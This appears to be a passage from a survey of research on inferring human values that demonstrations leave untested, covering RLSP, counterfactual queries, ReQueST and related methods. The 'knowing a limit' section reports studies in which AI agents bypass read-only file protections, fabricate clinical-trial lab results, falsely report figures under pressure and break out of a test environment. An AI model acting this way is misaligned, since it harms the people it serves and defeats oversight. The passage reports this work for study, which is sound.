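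Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grids, where the robot acted on a weighted sum of its instructions and the inferred reward. They compared this approach with following the instructions alone and with two general rules for avoiding side effects. One rule penalises any change to the room's measured features, and the other penalises actions that put possible future states out of reach.

| Test | Instructions alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
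| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the robot's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train in the room | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions mention train | Succeeds | Only if penalty is small | Only if penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instructions omit train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
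| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A robot with a rule against change immediately breaks the toy train to keep it from moving along its track. RLSP gives the train's position no weight, because the position doesn't help to explain the state of the room. In the battery test, a battery is gone and the train is still running, so RLSP infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, since using one up to run the train looks nearly the same as wanting to be rid of it. The robot still does the right thing despite this mistake about her values.

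The last test matters most for background values. Alice starts in a known corner, and the vase is far from the shortest path to her goal. Suppose a detour to the vase would lower her reward by 5 units. Even if she didn't care about the vase, it would have a 94% chance of surviving ten crossings, so finding it intact would only raise the learner's confidence that she cares from 50% to 52%. RLSP gives the vase a weight near zero, and the robot, whose goal lies in a different direction, breaks it on the way.

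Shah and colleagues' algorithm behaved better when it had less information about where Alice started. When it assumed she could have started anywhere, it avoided breaking the vase, because some of the histories it considered then took her near the vase. But this only makes the algorithm count opportunities to break the vase that the real Alice may never have had.

The learner also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns very little. If it assumes too long a time, it still tends to infer correctly what to avoid, since the vase seems to have survived for longer, but it underestimates how much she wants other things done. For example, if she has picked two apples and the learner assumes she had 100 steps to do it, it will infer that she doesn't want apples very much.

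### Simulating the past backwards

RLSP considers every possible past, which is feasible only in very small environments. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) sample likely pasts instead. They train one model to predict which action led to the present state and another to predict the state before that action. Alternating between the two simulates the past backwards, one step at a time. The algorithm then simulates forwards from the earlier state, choosing actions that suit its current estimate of the reward. It increases the reward for features more common in the backward runs and reduces it for features more common in the forward runs. If it currently estimates that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward runs but not in the backward runs, so the algorithm reduces the reward for a broken vase.

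They tested this on simulated robots, including a two-legged "cheetah". From a single snapshot of the cheetah running forwards, including the speed of its joints, the algorithm learned to run with a score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewards states that resemble the snapshot, scored 6,466. It also did better at running backwards, scoring 12,443 to the full algorithm's 5,730. Simulating the past was more useful for less obvious skills. When the snapshot showed the cheetah balancing on its front leg, only the full algorithm came close to imitating the skill, though its cheetah sometimes fell over.

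The cheetah is visibly running and balancing, so these results give little information about values that nobody is acting on. The researchers tested the vase and similar cases only in the original small grids, with features chosen by hand. There, the new algorithm succeeded wherever the old one had. The researchers found the backward models hard to train. They also assume that one person produced the present state and that the state reflects what this person wanted. The second assumption can fail, for example when a room is messy because its owner is too busy to clean it.

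### What takes no effort to preserve

In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, a less technical account of the work, Lindner and Shah (2021) ask the reader to imagine walking into a room with an elaborate house of cards. Most people would take care not to knock it over, even if they had never seen one like it, because somebody obviously put a lot of effort into building it.

The same reasoning implies that states that take no effort to bring about are uninformative. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) contrasts an intact vase with a dusty one. An intact vase in a busy room is evidence that someone cared about it, because keeping it intact takes effort and wouldn't happen under most reward functions. A vase gathers dust under most reward functions, so the dust is no evidence that anyone wanted it. Likewise, if people value something that would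 stay the same whatever they did, its presence gives the learner no reason to assign it any weight.

By this test, the commuters' safety is more informative than it seemed from the summer record. The risk is the same on both services, but it is as low as 1 in 10 million partly because people inspect the track and maintain the signals. If they stopped, trains would crash. A learner that looked at the railway as well as the passengers would therefore have evidence that somebody values passengers' lives. It would be less clear who does, since thousands of people work on a railway and some of them may care more about avoiding lawsuits than about protecting passengers.

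Passengers do nothing to keep the air in the carriage breathable. One who would give everything she owns for breathable air behaves just like one who has never thought about it, and both leave the carriage in the same state. If the carriage has ventilation, the learner might find some evidence in the work of the engineers who installed it. The oxygen in the atmosphere provides no such evidence, because nobody put it there. Shah and colleagues write that the atmosphere suits us in spite of what people do, so RLSP would not infer that we want it to stay that way. They consider this a minor problem for household robots, which can't alter the atmosphere, and a potentially important one for more capable systems.

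## The view that untested values can be predicted from other knowledge

We can know that the commuters want breathable air without studying them, because we know that people die without oxygen and that the commuters would rather live. On this view, a learner that knew enough about a person, or about people in general, could predict many background values in the same way, without seeing anyone act on them.

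In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He represents a person's values as a function $V$ that assigns a number to every outcome she cares about, according to how she would judge it if she encountered it. Even if a learner works out $V$ correctly for everything her behaviour reveals, it still has to predict the rest. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had the chance to run away from one. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable. A machine that picks the next song only needs to model what people think of songs, but one that could cause an unprecedented catastrophe needs to model what they would think of that catastrophe.

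De Font-Reaulx believes the problem is solvable, because people value many things for what they lead to. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, since it would threaten his health. In another example, if we know that Miriam doesn't want flu and believes the vaccine will help, we can predict that she will want to be vaccinated. We can also infer that she doesn't want flu from seeing her get the vaccine.

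### Value passed from one outcome to another

De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value of any outcome $o$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The first term, $r(o)$, is the outcome's intrinsic value, meaning what it is worth to her for its own sake. Each $x_i$ is another outcome that $o$ makes more or less likely. His definition of Impact simplifies to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = [V(x) - V(\text{not } x)] \times [P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \text{not } o)]$$

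This is how much $x$ matters to her, multiplied by how much she thinks $o$ would change its probability. If Miriam is already immune, the vaccine doesn't change her chance of flu, so it is worth nothing to her.

We can apply this to the 10-minute service, which costs the same as the train, saves ten minutes and raises the risk of death from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. Suppose that death counts as a loss of 1,000,000 minutes and that she has no feelings about the ride itself. Compared with the train, the service is worth

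$$10 - 1{,}000{,}000 \times (10^{-4} - 10^{-7}) = 10 - 99.9 = -89.9 \text{ minutes}$$

The learner should therefore refuse it, even though no choice in the summer record involved a difference in risk.

The answer is the same for any loss above about 100,000 minutes, or 70 days, and a commuter with 40 years left would lose about 21 million. If being on a train is no worse for her than being dead, losing a minute of life should be at least as bad for her as spending that minute on a train. At 50 cents a minute, her remaining life is then worth about \$10.5 million to her. This estimate is rough because it treats a minute in 40 years' time, asleep or awake, like a minute today. But it connects the weight on time, which the learner can observe, to the weight on survival, which it can't, because death takes away all the minutes that would have followed.

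### Where the reasons run out

The formula can only pass on value from outcomes that already have some. De Font-Reaulx quotes Hume on a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but who can give no further reason why he hates pain. The Impact terms can't supply a value like this, so the learner has to learn $r(o)$ some other way.

Suppose a commuter wants tigers to survive for their own sake, and none of her journeys affects tigers. A learner that reasons from the value she places on time, money and health will give tigers no weight. De Font-Reaulx lists the preservation of the tiger, burgers and Liverpool scoring among the things people value that have nothing obvious in common, but he concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. His argument shows that people derive many of their values from more basic ones, but not that the basic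 ones are few.

False beliefs cause a different difficulty. The formula uses the person's own probabilities, so it predicts what she wants given her beliefs, even if they are mistaken. If she thinks the 10-minute service is as safe as the train, it is worth +10 minutes to her, whereas the true risks give −89.9. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which figure a machine should act on. His example is a smoker who falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health and would otherwise stop. Using the true risks seems clearly right for the commuter, who would presumably be glad of the correction, but less clearly right for someone who fasts to please a god that the machine's designer doesn't believe in. If the machine replaced that person's beliefs with the designer's, it would assign little value to her fasting.

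The learner also needs a source for the basic values, and it can't infer the figure of 1,000,000 minutes from the summer record. It might infer the figure from a commuter's precautions, but this has the usual problems of inferring values from behaviour. Miriam's employer may have required her vaccination. The learner also has to assume that she pursues her aims sensibly, and the planner-and-reward theorem shows that behaviour can't establish this.

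De Font-Reaulx blames part of the difficulty on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). He argues that an IRL learner would naturally infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would have no way to represent that she wants it in order to avoid flu. This seems too harsh, because a learner whose model of the environment includes flu can assign the reward to being free of flu instead. But neither the learner nor his formula can determine from her choice alone which assignment is right.

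His confidence about Macron's cousin comes from assuming that the cousin values his health, as people generally do, and not from the cousin's behaviour.

### Borrowing values from other people

A learner could likewise start from what other people value. Suppose studies in other towns had found that nearly everyone values avoiding their own death at more than \$1 million, and that a typical figure is \$10 million. The learner could use these findings as its prior for each commuter. It could then reject the 10-minute service, which is worth taking only for someone who values avoiding death at less than about \$50,000. But it still couldn't decide whether a particular commuter should pay \$1 for a seat that lowers her risk of death by 1 in 10 million, because that depends on whether she values avoiding death at more or less than \$10 million.

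De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistics about other people can solve the whole problem. Spotify can predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like, but many situations are too personal for other people's preferences to be a good guide, and there are no statistics on unprecedented outcomes. This is a strong objection to predicting every outcome from correlations, but a weaker one to inferring only basic values from other people and then reasoning about what each outcome leads to, as he does with the scorpion.

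Knowing something about the individual also helps. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) tests how well language models predict which action a person will choose in a moral dilemma. The models did best when given the person's moral values, and nearly as well when given a description of the person. They did worse in Arabic and Hindi than in English and Spanish, so predictions from other knowledge may be least reliable for people whose languages are less common in the training data.

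Another approach, used by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, is for designers to list the values by name before the learner estimates how much weight each person gives them. The learner also estimates how well each situation or action serves each value, which the researchers call the value's grounding. Designers can use psychologists' lists of basic human values, or conversations with the people affected, to choose which values to name.

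If safety is on the list of values, the learner will consider it, but it can't infer how much weight a person gives safety from choices among equally safe routes. Values that vary together cause a similar problem, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that such correlations complicate learning in their Shanghai simulation.

### What language models can add

People write about many things that they rarely or never have to choose between. Language models are trained on this writing, including numerous statements that people want to stay alive, and researchers have begun to use such models to infer values that demonstrations leave untested.

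Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use one to tell a robot what matters. The robot's arm hands over a mug of coffee on a table with a laptop and a person nearby. Nineteen numbers describe the situation, and a few demonstrations are compatible with many ways of using them. The language model reads an instruction, such as to stay away from the laptop, and marks which of the 19 numbers are relevant. Training then penalises the reward function for depending on the others:

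$$\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1-m_j)\,\big|r(s^{(j)}) - r(s)\big|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the situation $s$ with random noise added to number $j$.

In simulation, the demonstrators cared about up to five features, including the mug's distance from the person's face. Each feature could count for, against or not at all, which gives 242 possible preferences. A method that used the instruction only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as this one. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, the movements this method chose fell short of the best available by 44.8% less on average than the other method's.

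Given clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Given vague instructions, such as "Stay away" with no object, it missed 9% of the relevant numbers, and nearly half of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. When a language model first compared the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person meant, the share of marked numbers that were irrelevant fell to 30%, but the share of relevant numbers missed rose to 12%.

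A language model can correctly identify what is relevant to an instruction and still harm background values. If the instruction is to stay away from the laptop, Hwang and colleagues count only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant. Training therefore makes the reward function insensitive to the person's position, although few people want a robot to carry hot coffee over their heads. To protect a background value, the language model would have to mark as relevant what people care about as well as what they mention.

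Language models can also write the reward function. *GRACE* (2025) describes a method in which they study demonstrations, write a reward function as a computer program and improve it over many rounds. The paper reports accurate rewards that also work on data held back from training. A designer can read the program and notice that it leaves out the risk of death. But if that risk never varied in the demonstrations, nothing in them would lead the search to favour a program that includes it.

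*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a method better suited to this problem. It starts from a prior reward, which may come from a language model, and uses people's preferences to correct it. If the language model gives death a large negative weight and no comparison involves a risk of death, the data neither confirm that weight nor give a reason to remove it.

The same idea works better for facts about the world. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model proposes how an environment works, and observations then test the proposal and can correct mistakes, such as a wrong prediction of where an action leads. But observing the commuters' journeys for another summer would not reveal a mistake about how much they fear death.

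### Predicting judgements about unfamiliar cases

Language models can predict much of what people approve of in ordinary cases. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 200 acceptable and 200 unacceptable scenarios that its researchers had not written. The typical model scored a randomly chosen acceptable scenario higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one about 90% of the time. Dillion and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings.

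In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) suspected that the high correlation depended on familiar wording. They changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering only a few words, or even one letter. People and several language models then rated both versions. These are some of the average ratings from people and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Positive numbers mean moral and negative numbers mean immoral.

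| Original action | Reworded action | People: original, reworded | GPT-4o-mini: original, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | Closing it on an elderly mosquito | −2.4, 1.2 | −3.5, −3.3 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.9, 0.5 | −3.9, −3.8 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself | Paying debts before buying food for one's children | 2.6, −0.3 | 3.7, 3.8 |
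| Copying a classmate's exam answers | Copying a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.2, −1.3 | −3.8, −2.4 |

The third row is the closest to a background value. Paying one's debts first seems admirable as long as the children have enough to eat, which the original scenario did not need to mention. When the reworded scenario made this an issue, people changed their judgments, but the model's rating stayed the same. People also disagreed widely about most of the reworded cases, while the model's ratings barely varied, so a learner that relied on those ratings would be overconfident about these cases.

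The model did respond to the change from answers to notes, so it wasn't ignoring the new words. Newer models may well do better, and Schröder and colleagues chose the rewordings to mislead. But they report notable differences from people even for Centaur, which its developers trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

People may write about a value even when their behaviour never tests it. The risk of death never varies in the commuters' record, but people often write about it, so a language model should easily predict the commuters' attitude to the 10-minute service. The model is more likely to fail on outcomes that are missing from both the behaviour and the text, such as the effects of a new technology. Checking its predictions about such outcomes would require human answers, and Schröder and colleagues cite the argument that a researcher who has to collect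 those answers might as well use them instead of the model's.

### Knowing a limit and respecting it

A machine that can predict that people would object to an action may still take it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this difference between what a model predicts and how it acts the knowing-doing gap.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested whether AI agents, meaning language models that can take actions, respect requirements that users leave unstated. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should spare active projects and files that have no backup. The agents worked in simulated phone environments where they could find such facts by looking. Of 16 models, the best met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. In the 56 scenarios involving serious, irreversible harm, the models' success rates ranged from 5.4%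 to 50%.

These figures overestimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, and developers have since released stronger models. In a sample of partial failures, one common mistake was acting without first checking for relevant information, such as a calendar clash. An agent may never check for backups even though it knows that people don't want to lose their work.

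Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used more realistic conditions. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model take over as the user partway through, with three recent coding agents continuing the work. When the user only asked questions, the agents still changed files in 6 to 31 of the 100 sessions, depending on the agent. A human reviewer found some of these edits harmless because they affected only comments or documents.

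When the agents needed to change a read-only file, they got around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. Lim and Neo point out that an agent could have mistaken the protection for a fault, so they added a written rule against changing such files. The count then fell to zero for two of the agents and to 13 for the third. This large drop suggests that agents may not respect limits that nobody thinks to state.

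Models don't always keep to stated limits either. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave 12 models explicit rules and a target that was hard to meet honestly. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified, so it altered the laboratory results of the other 25. Across 40 scenarios, the share of runs in which a model broke the rules ranged from 0% to 62.8%. When later asked to judge their own conduct, the 11 models that had broken rules each recognised between 60.9% and 95.7% of their violations as unethical. Ignorance of the rules therefore explains few of these failures, though a model that recognises a violation afterwards may not have considered it at the time.

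Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked small open models to judge what should be done in a scenario and, separately, to act in it. In one scenario, a hospital worker must report an average waiting time of 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers, requires a figure below 30. One model, OLMo-3-7B, judged that she should report the true figure. When put in her place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts. It acted against its judgement in about one in five scenarios.

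The gap seems to depend on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each built an assistant from the same Llama 3.1 base model, and only Meta's showed the gap. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced the gap. But when following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule. So more reasoning may do little to help a model act on a value that nobody has written down.

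Agents do apply some unstated norms. *Trilemma* (2026) reports that agents that had broken out of a test environment during an attack on the AI company Hugging Face still refused to email a real person, because the message was probably unwanted. It suggests that agents hold very different standards for actions against computer systems and actions that involve people. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) also found large differences between topics. Models that recognised a harm still gave guidance on it in 4% of trafficking cases and 79% of surveillance cases. Because of these differences, a test of one value is weak evidence about another.

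An agent that is unsure could ask. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, counts 276 cases in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 in which it asked unnecessarily. Some developers' written standards already cover limits that nobody has stated. The standard in *SIGMA* (2026) requires a model to avoid anything the people it works for have prohibited or "would prohibit if asked", so the model has to predict their answer to a question nobody has asked them.

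## The view that people should be asked about situations that have not happened

A learner that needs to know how much a commuter values her safety could ask her. The summer record contains no choice between a faster journey and a safer one, but she can imagine such a choice, and asking her about it puts no one in danger. Researchers call this kind of question a counterfactual query.

A survey can ask a city's residents about the risks of an icy winter without exposing them to deadly danger, as an experiment would. The learner can also ask about trades that nobody should have to make, such as how much time or money a commuter would give up to keep the air breathable. Her answer may not match what she would do, but it is evidence where the behavioural record has none.

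### What a person can be asked to do

In the simplest query, the learner asks the commuter to choose between two imagined options. If she values a minute at 50 cents and prefers the train to the 10-minute service, with its 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the learner can conclude that she values avoiding her own death at about \$50,000 or more. As with real choices, one comparison gives only an upper or lower limit on the value.

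A rating can provide much more information. If she says the new service would be \$994 worse for her than the train, that answer alone puts the value at \$10 million. Few people could give such a figure, so researchers often ask for a coarser label, such as good, neutral or unsafe.

She could also act inside a driving simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. Each action she takes there is a choice over the others she could have taken, so a few minutes of driving provide many comparisons.

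Choices and ratings don't show a person's reasons. A commuter who turns down a new transport service may be afraid of dying or may dislike the seats, and a learner that picks the wrong explanation will mispredict her choices about other journeys. Asking her to explain can establish which feature mattered, but seldom how much, since "it's too dangerous" is consistent with her placing any value above \$50,000 on avoiding death.

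### Choosing a question

People tire of answering questions, so the learner should pick the ones that teach it most. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a commuter valuing the avoidance of her death at \$0, \$1 million or \$10 million. It asks whether she would accept an added 1 in 100,000 risk of death to save \$50. Depending on which value is right, the added risk is as bad for her as losing \$0, \$10 or \$100, so she says yes in the first two cases and no in the third.

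The expected information from a question is

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_w P(w)\, H(\text{answer} \mid w)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what she will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it already knew her weight $w$, which is zero if she answers reliably. The \$50 question therefore yields

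$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

| Question | Answer at \$0 | At \$1 million | At \$10 million | Information about the value of avoiding death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train or bus, equally safe? | Train | Train | Train | 0 bits |
| Accept 1 in 100,000 to save \$200? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| Accept 1 in 100,000 to save \$50? | Yes | Yes | No | 0.92 bits |
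| Accept 1 in 100,000 to save \$5? | Yes | No | No | 0.92 bits |

The \$200 question shows that varying the risk isn't enough. The candidate values also have to predict different answers.

If she answers noisily, with $\beta$ at 1, the \$50 question still yields almost exactly 0.92 bits, because the better answer is always worth at least \$40 more. Dividing both the risk and the saving by 100 reduces this to about 0.035 bits. As with experiments, higher stakes yield more information, but here the commuters only have to imagine the risk.

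Two equally informative questions can differ in usefulness. Suppose the learner must decide whether to book the 10-minute service. Its mean estimate of the value she puts on avoiding death is about \$3.7 million, so it refuses. Neither answer to the \$50 question would change that decision, since even a yes leaves a mean of \$500,000. The \$5 question has a one in three chance of showing that she puts no value on avoiding death. In that case the learner should book the new service, which is then worth \$5 more to her than the train. For this decision, the \$5 question is therefore worth about \$1.67 per journey, while the \$50 question is worth nothing. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

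### Learning from behaviour that never happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, an algorithm that uses heuristics to choose which questions to ask. Ideally, the learner would choose questions by their value of information, but it can't compute this in a realistic environment because it would have to average over every course of events that might follow once it had updated its reward function. It also may not know in advance where the machine will be used.

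A runaway train that a conductor can divert onto another track illustrates the idea. In the cases a learner usually sees, either one track is empty or fewer people are on the current track than on the other. Someone who wants as few deaths as possible and someone who refuses to harm anyone by acting would agree in all of these cases. To tell them apart, the learner has to ask about a rarer case, with more people on the current track and at least one on the other.

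ReQueST first collects data from a machine acting at random and trains a model to predict what each action leads to. It then uses the model to invent a course of events $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J$ measures the usefulness of a question about $\tau$, $p$ is the probability of $\tau$ under the model, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. The user labels each step of $\tau$ as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn to predict the labels. The learner generates new questions until the user is satisfied, and a machine acts on the learned reward only after that.

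The algorithm uses four versions of $J$. The first selects behaviour on which the networks disagree. The second selects behaviour the networks rate highly, so that the user can catch mistaken ratings a machine would otherwise exploit. The third selects behaviour they rate as terrible, to check that they identify danger correctly. The fourth selects behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled.

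In one test, a machine had to reach a goal on a map without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner opposite the trap and rarely went near the trap, but in the final test it started close to it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any of them, and its machine never entered the trap. Two other learners were limited to questions about behaviour that had occurred in the training environment. They learned about none of the unsafe positions, and their machines failed 75% of the time.

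The conditions favoured ReQueST. The researchers wrote the model of movement themselves, the learner could ask about any point on the map, and a program supplied the user's labels. The researchers found that when a machine starts in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST does no better than asking about real behaviour, and sometimes does worse.

A car-racing game was a harder test, because the learner had to build its own model from images. Questions about terrible behaviour helped most here, because the car seldom left the road unless the learner looked for such cases. The learner did best when it asked only about events that were possible under its model, as unrealistic images can be hard for a person to label. On the map, it had needed to ask about unrealistic events too. A learner trained on ordinary commuting would face the same dilemma. Realistic questions could be easier for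 people to answer, but they would rarely cover fatal journeys, which would be very unlikely under its model.

The labels also don't show how large a loss is. On the map, Reddy and colleagues fixed the reward at 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. Their learner can therefore infer which situations people consider unsafe, but the designer decides how much time or money it should give up to avoid them. Asking people to compare options with a stated risk and a stated saving would provide evidence about how much to give up.

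Reddy and colleagues concede that random exploration may itself be dangerous. They suggest training the model on safe demonstrations or records of past failures instead, and point out that one model can serve many later tasks. They also doubt that users can judge every kind of behaviour, and give managing a public transport system as an example.

### Later methods

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST to three-dimensional environments. It reports about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires, and argues that the number could approach zero if the training data came from tasks people were already doing. This assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe situations when they see them. A film of an uneventful trip on the 10-minute service would look safe, so a question about that service would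 have to state the risk.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) object that ReQueST keeps the user involved for a long time while it computes new questions. In their method, DROPJ, the learner builds a simulator from old recordings, and a person drives in it for a few minutes and is free to leave the road. The learner then shows them pairs of short clips from these drives. They say which clip they prefer and whether safety was the reason.

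The person's reason for preferring a clip determines how strongly the learner should favour it. In one version of the scheme, an ordinary preference sets the target probability of choosing that clip at 0.75, and a preference based on safety sets it at 1. Under the noisily rational formula, with $\beta$ at 1, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, while a probability of 1 would require an infinite difference. In experiments with real users, safety reasons could make the driving much safer in the respects users had named, though they sometimes made performance or other aspects of safety worse. Because the designer chose the targets, the method can't show how much more a safety reason matters to the person than an ordinary one.

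People may reward a simulator's mistakes. *RENEW* (2026) describes a maze in which a faulty simulator lets the machine pass through walls. A person comparing two routes may prefer the impossible one because it is faster, which reinforces the error. RENEW instead corrects the simulator using people's judgements about which imagined events are physically plausible. This works for errors people can see, such as passing through walls, but commuters couldn't tell by looking that a simulator had left out a 1 in 10,000 risk.

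Another approach uses the learner's current beliefs to choose what to ask. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) introduced CRED, which samples possible weights, works out how a machine would behave under each set and asks the person to compare the results. *CRED* (2026) explains that the learner first narrows its sample to weights that differ as much as possible.

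Different weights can produce the same behaviour. In the summer town, a learner that valued avoiding death at \$0 and one that valued it at \$10 million would both choose the train, leaving nothing to compare. CRED therefore varies the environment as well. If it added the 10-minute service, the first learner would take that and the second would stay on the train. In the 2025 paper's tests on grid worlds and street-map navigation, CRED learned rewards in fewer rounds than earlier methods, and the rewards transferred better to new environments. However, working out the behaviour for each set of weights can take a long time.

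*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) asks about a feature that the demonstrations leave underspecified. In its user study, participants saw three robot movements and then answered 10 comparisons in each of two tasks. The underspecified feature concerned a laptop in one task and a person in the other. Some participants first read an explanation that named the feature, and the study tested whether this improved what the robot learned.

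The researchers showed the movements in simulation because a real robot might have hurt someone. A safety filter would have prevented that, but the robot would then have shown only acceptable behaviour. The researchers cite evidence that reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. Data from a filtered robot would have much the same gap as data from a commuter who never boards the dangerous van.

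### How many questions it takes

A yes-or-no answer yields at most one bit of information. Locating a single weight to within one hundredth of its possible range takes about 6.6 bits, so the learner needs at least seven questions. With 100 features, it needs more than 660. If the importance of each feature can also depend on each of the others, there are 4,950 more weights, and the minimum rises to more than 33,000 questions. Noisy answers would increase the number of questions needed in each case.

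Ratings are more efficient. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) imagine finding out what a child called Alice likes in stories. Four features matter: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. She rates four stories.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear | Scary | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
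| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 give two equations in two unknowns, and solving them gives a weight of 2 on non-linear storytelling and −1 on moral lessons. The other two stories then give a weight of −2 on rule-breaking and 1 on scariness. If the learner already knew that a child's weight on scariness is always the negative of her weight on moral lessons, it would not need story 3.

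This requires exact ratings and a complete list of features. Lang and Forré acknowledge that people may not be able to express their values as numbers, which is one reason researchers usually ask for choices.

### What the person believes she is judging

Alice's ratings depend on what she thinks is in the stories. Lang and Forré describe an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, but people watching the video thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. A learner given their beliefs could attribute the feedback to grasping instead of hovering.

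Let $\lambda_i$ be how much of feature $i$ an outcome really contains, $\epsilon_i$ how much the person believes it contains, and $R_i$ how much she values the feature. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{her rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

Suppose a learner shows the commuter an imagined trip on the 10-minute service without mentioning the risk. She notices only that it is 10 minutes faster than the train and rates it \$5 better. A learner that assumes she knew about the risk will infer that she puts no value on avoiding death, while one that models her beliefs will infer that her rating is not evidence about her attitude to risk.

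In Lang and Forré's example, a person rates four samples of computer code. She believes none has a security flaw, but one does. Her ratings are therefore compatible with any weight on security flaws, even a positive one, so a machine trained on them might add flaws deliberately. Adding a fifth sample in which she notices a flaw solves the problem. She still misses the earlier flaw, but this does no harm as long as the learning method accounts for her missing it.

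They call what the ratings leave undetermined "the ambiguity". It contains every change in the reward function that would alter the true value of some outcome without altering any rating. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features the rater believes she has seen can be added and subtracted to produce every combination that can occur. For the commuters, this means they must believe that the risk of death differs in at least one question.

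Assumptions about the person can also remove ambiguity. In another example, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid containing a button, which the person wants it to press. She watches from below, so she can tell which column the hand and the button are in, but not which row. The learner can't rule out a reward function that gives 1 for pressing in a certain position and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image, because the person can't tell the two positions apart and the 1 and the −1 cancel out in her ratings.

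She presumably doesn't care which way up the grid is. If the learner assumes that rotating or reflecting the grid makes no difference to her, only three arrangements remain: the hand is on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. Given that only pressing can earn a reward, her ratings then determine the whole reward function. Lang and Forré call features like hers invariant, meaning they stay the same when the grid is rotated or reflected. Unlike a background value, they can still vary between situations.

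All of this assumes the learner knows what the person believes. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model of those beliefs can be enough, if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large AI model, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They present this as a preliminary idea that still needs experiments.

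### Testing a learner with a few questions

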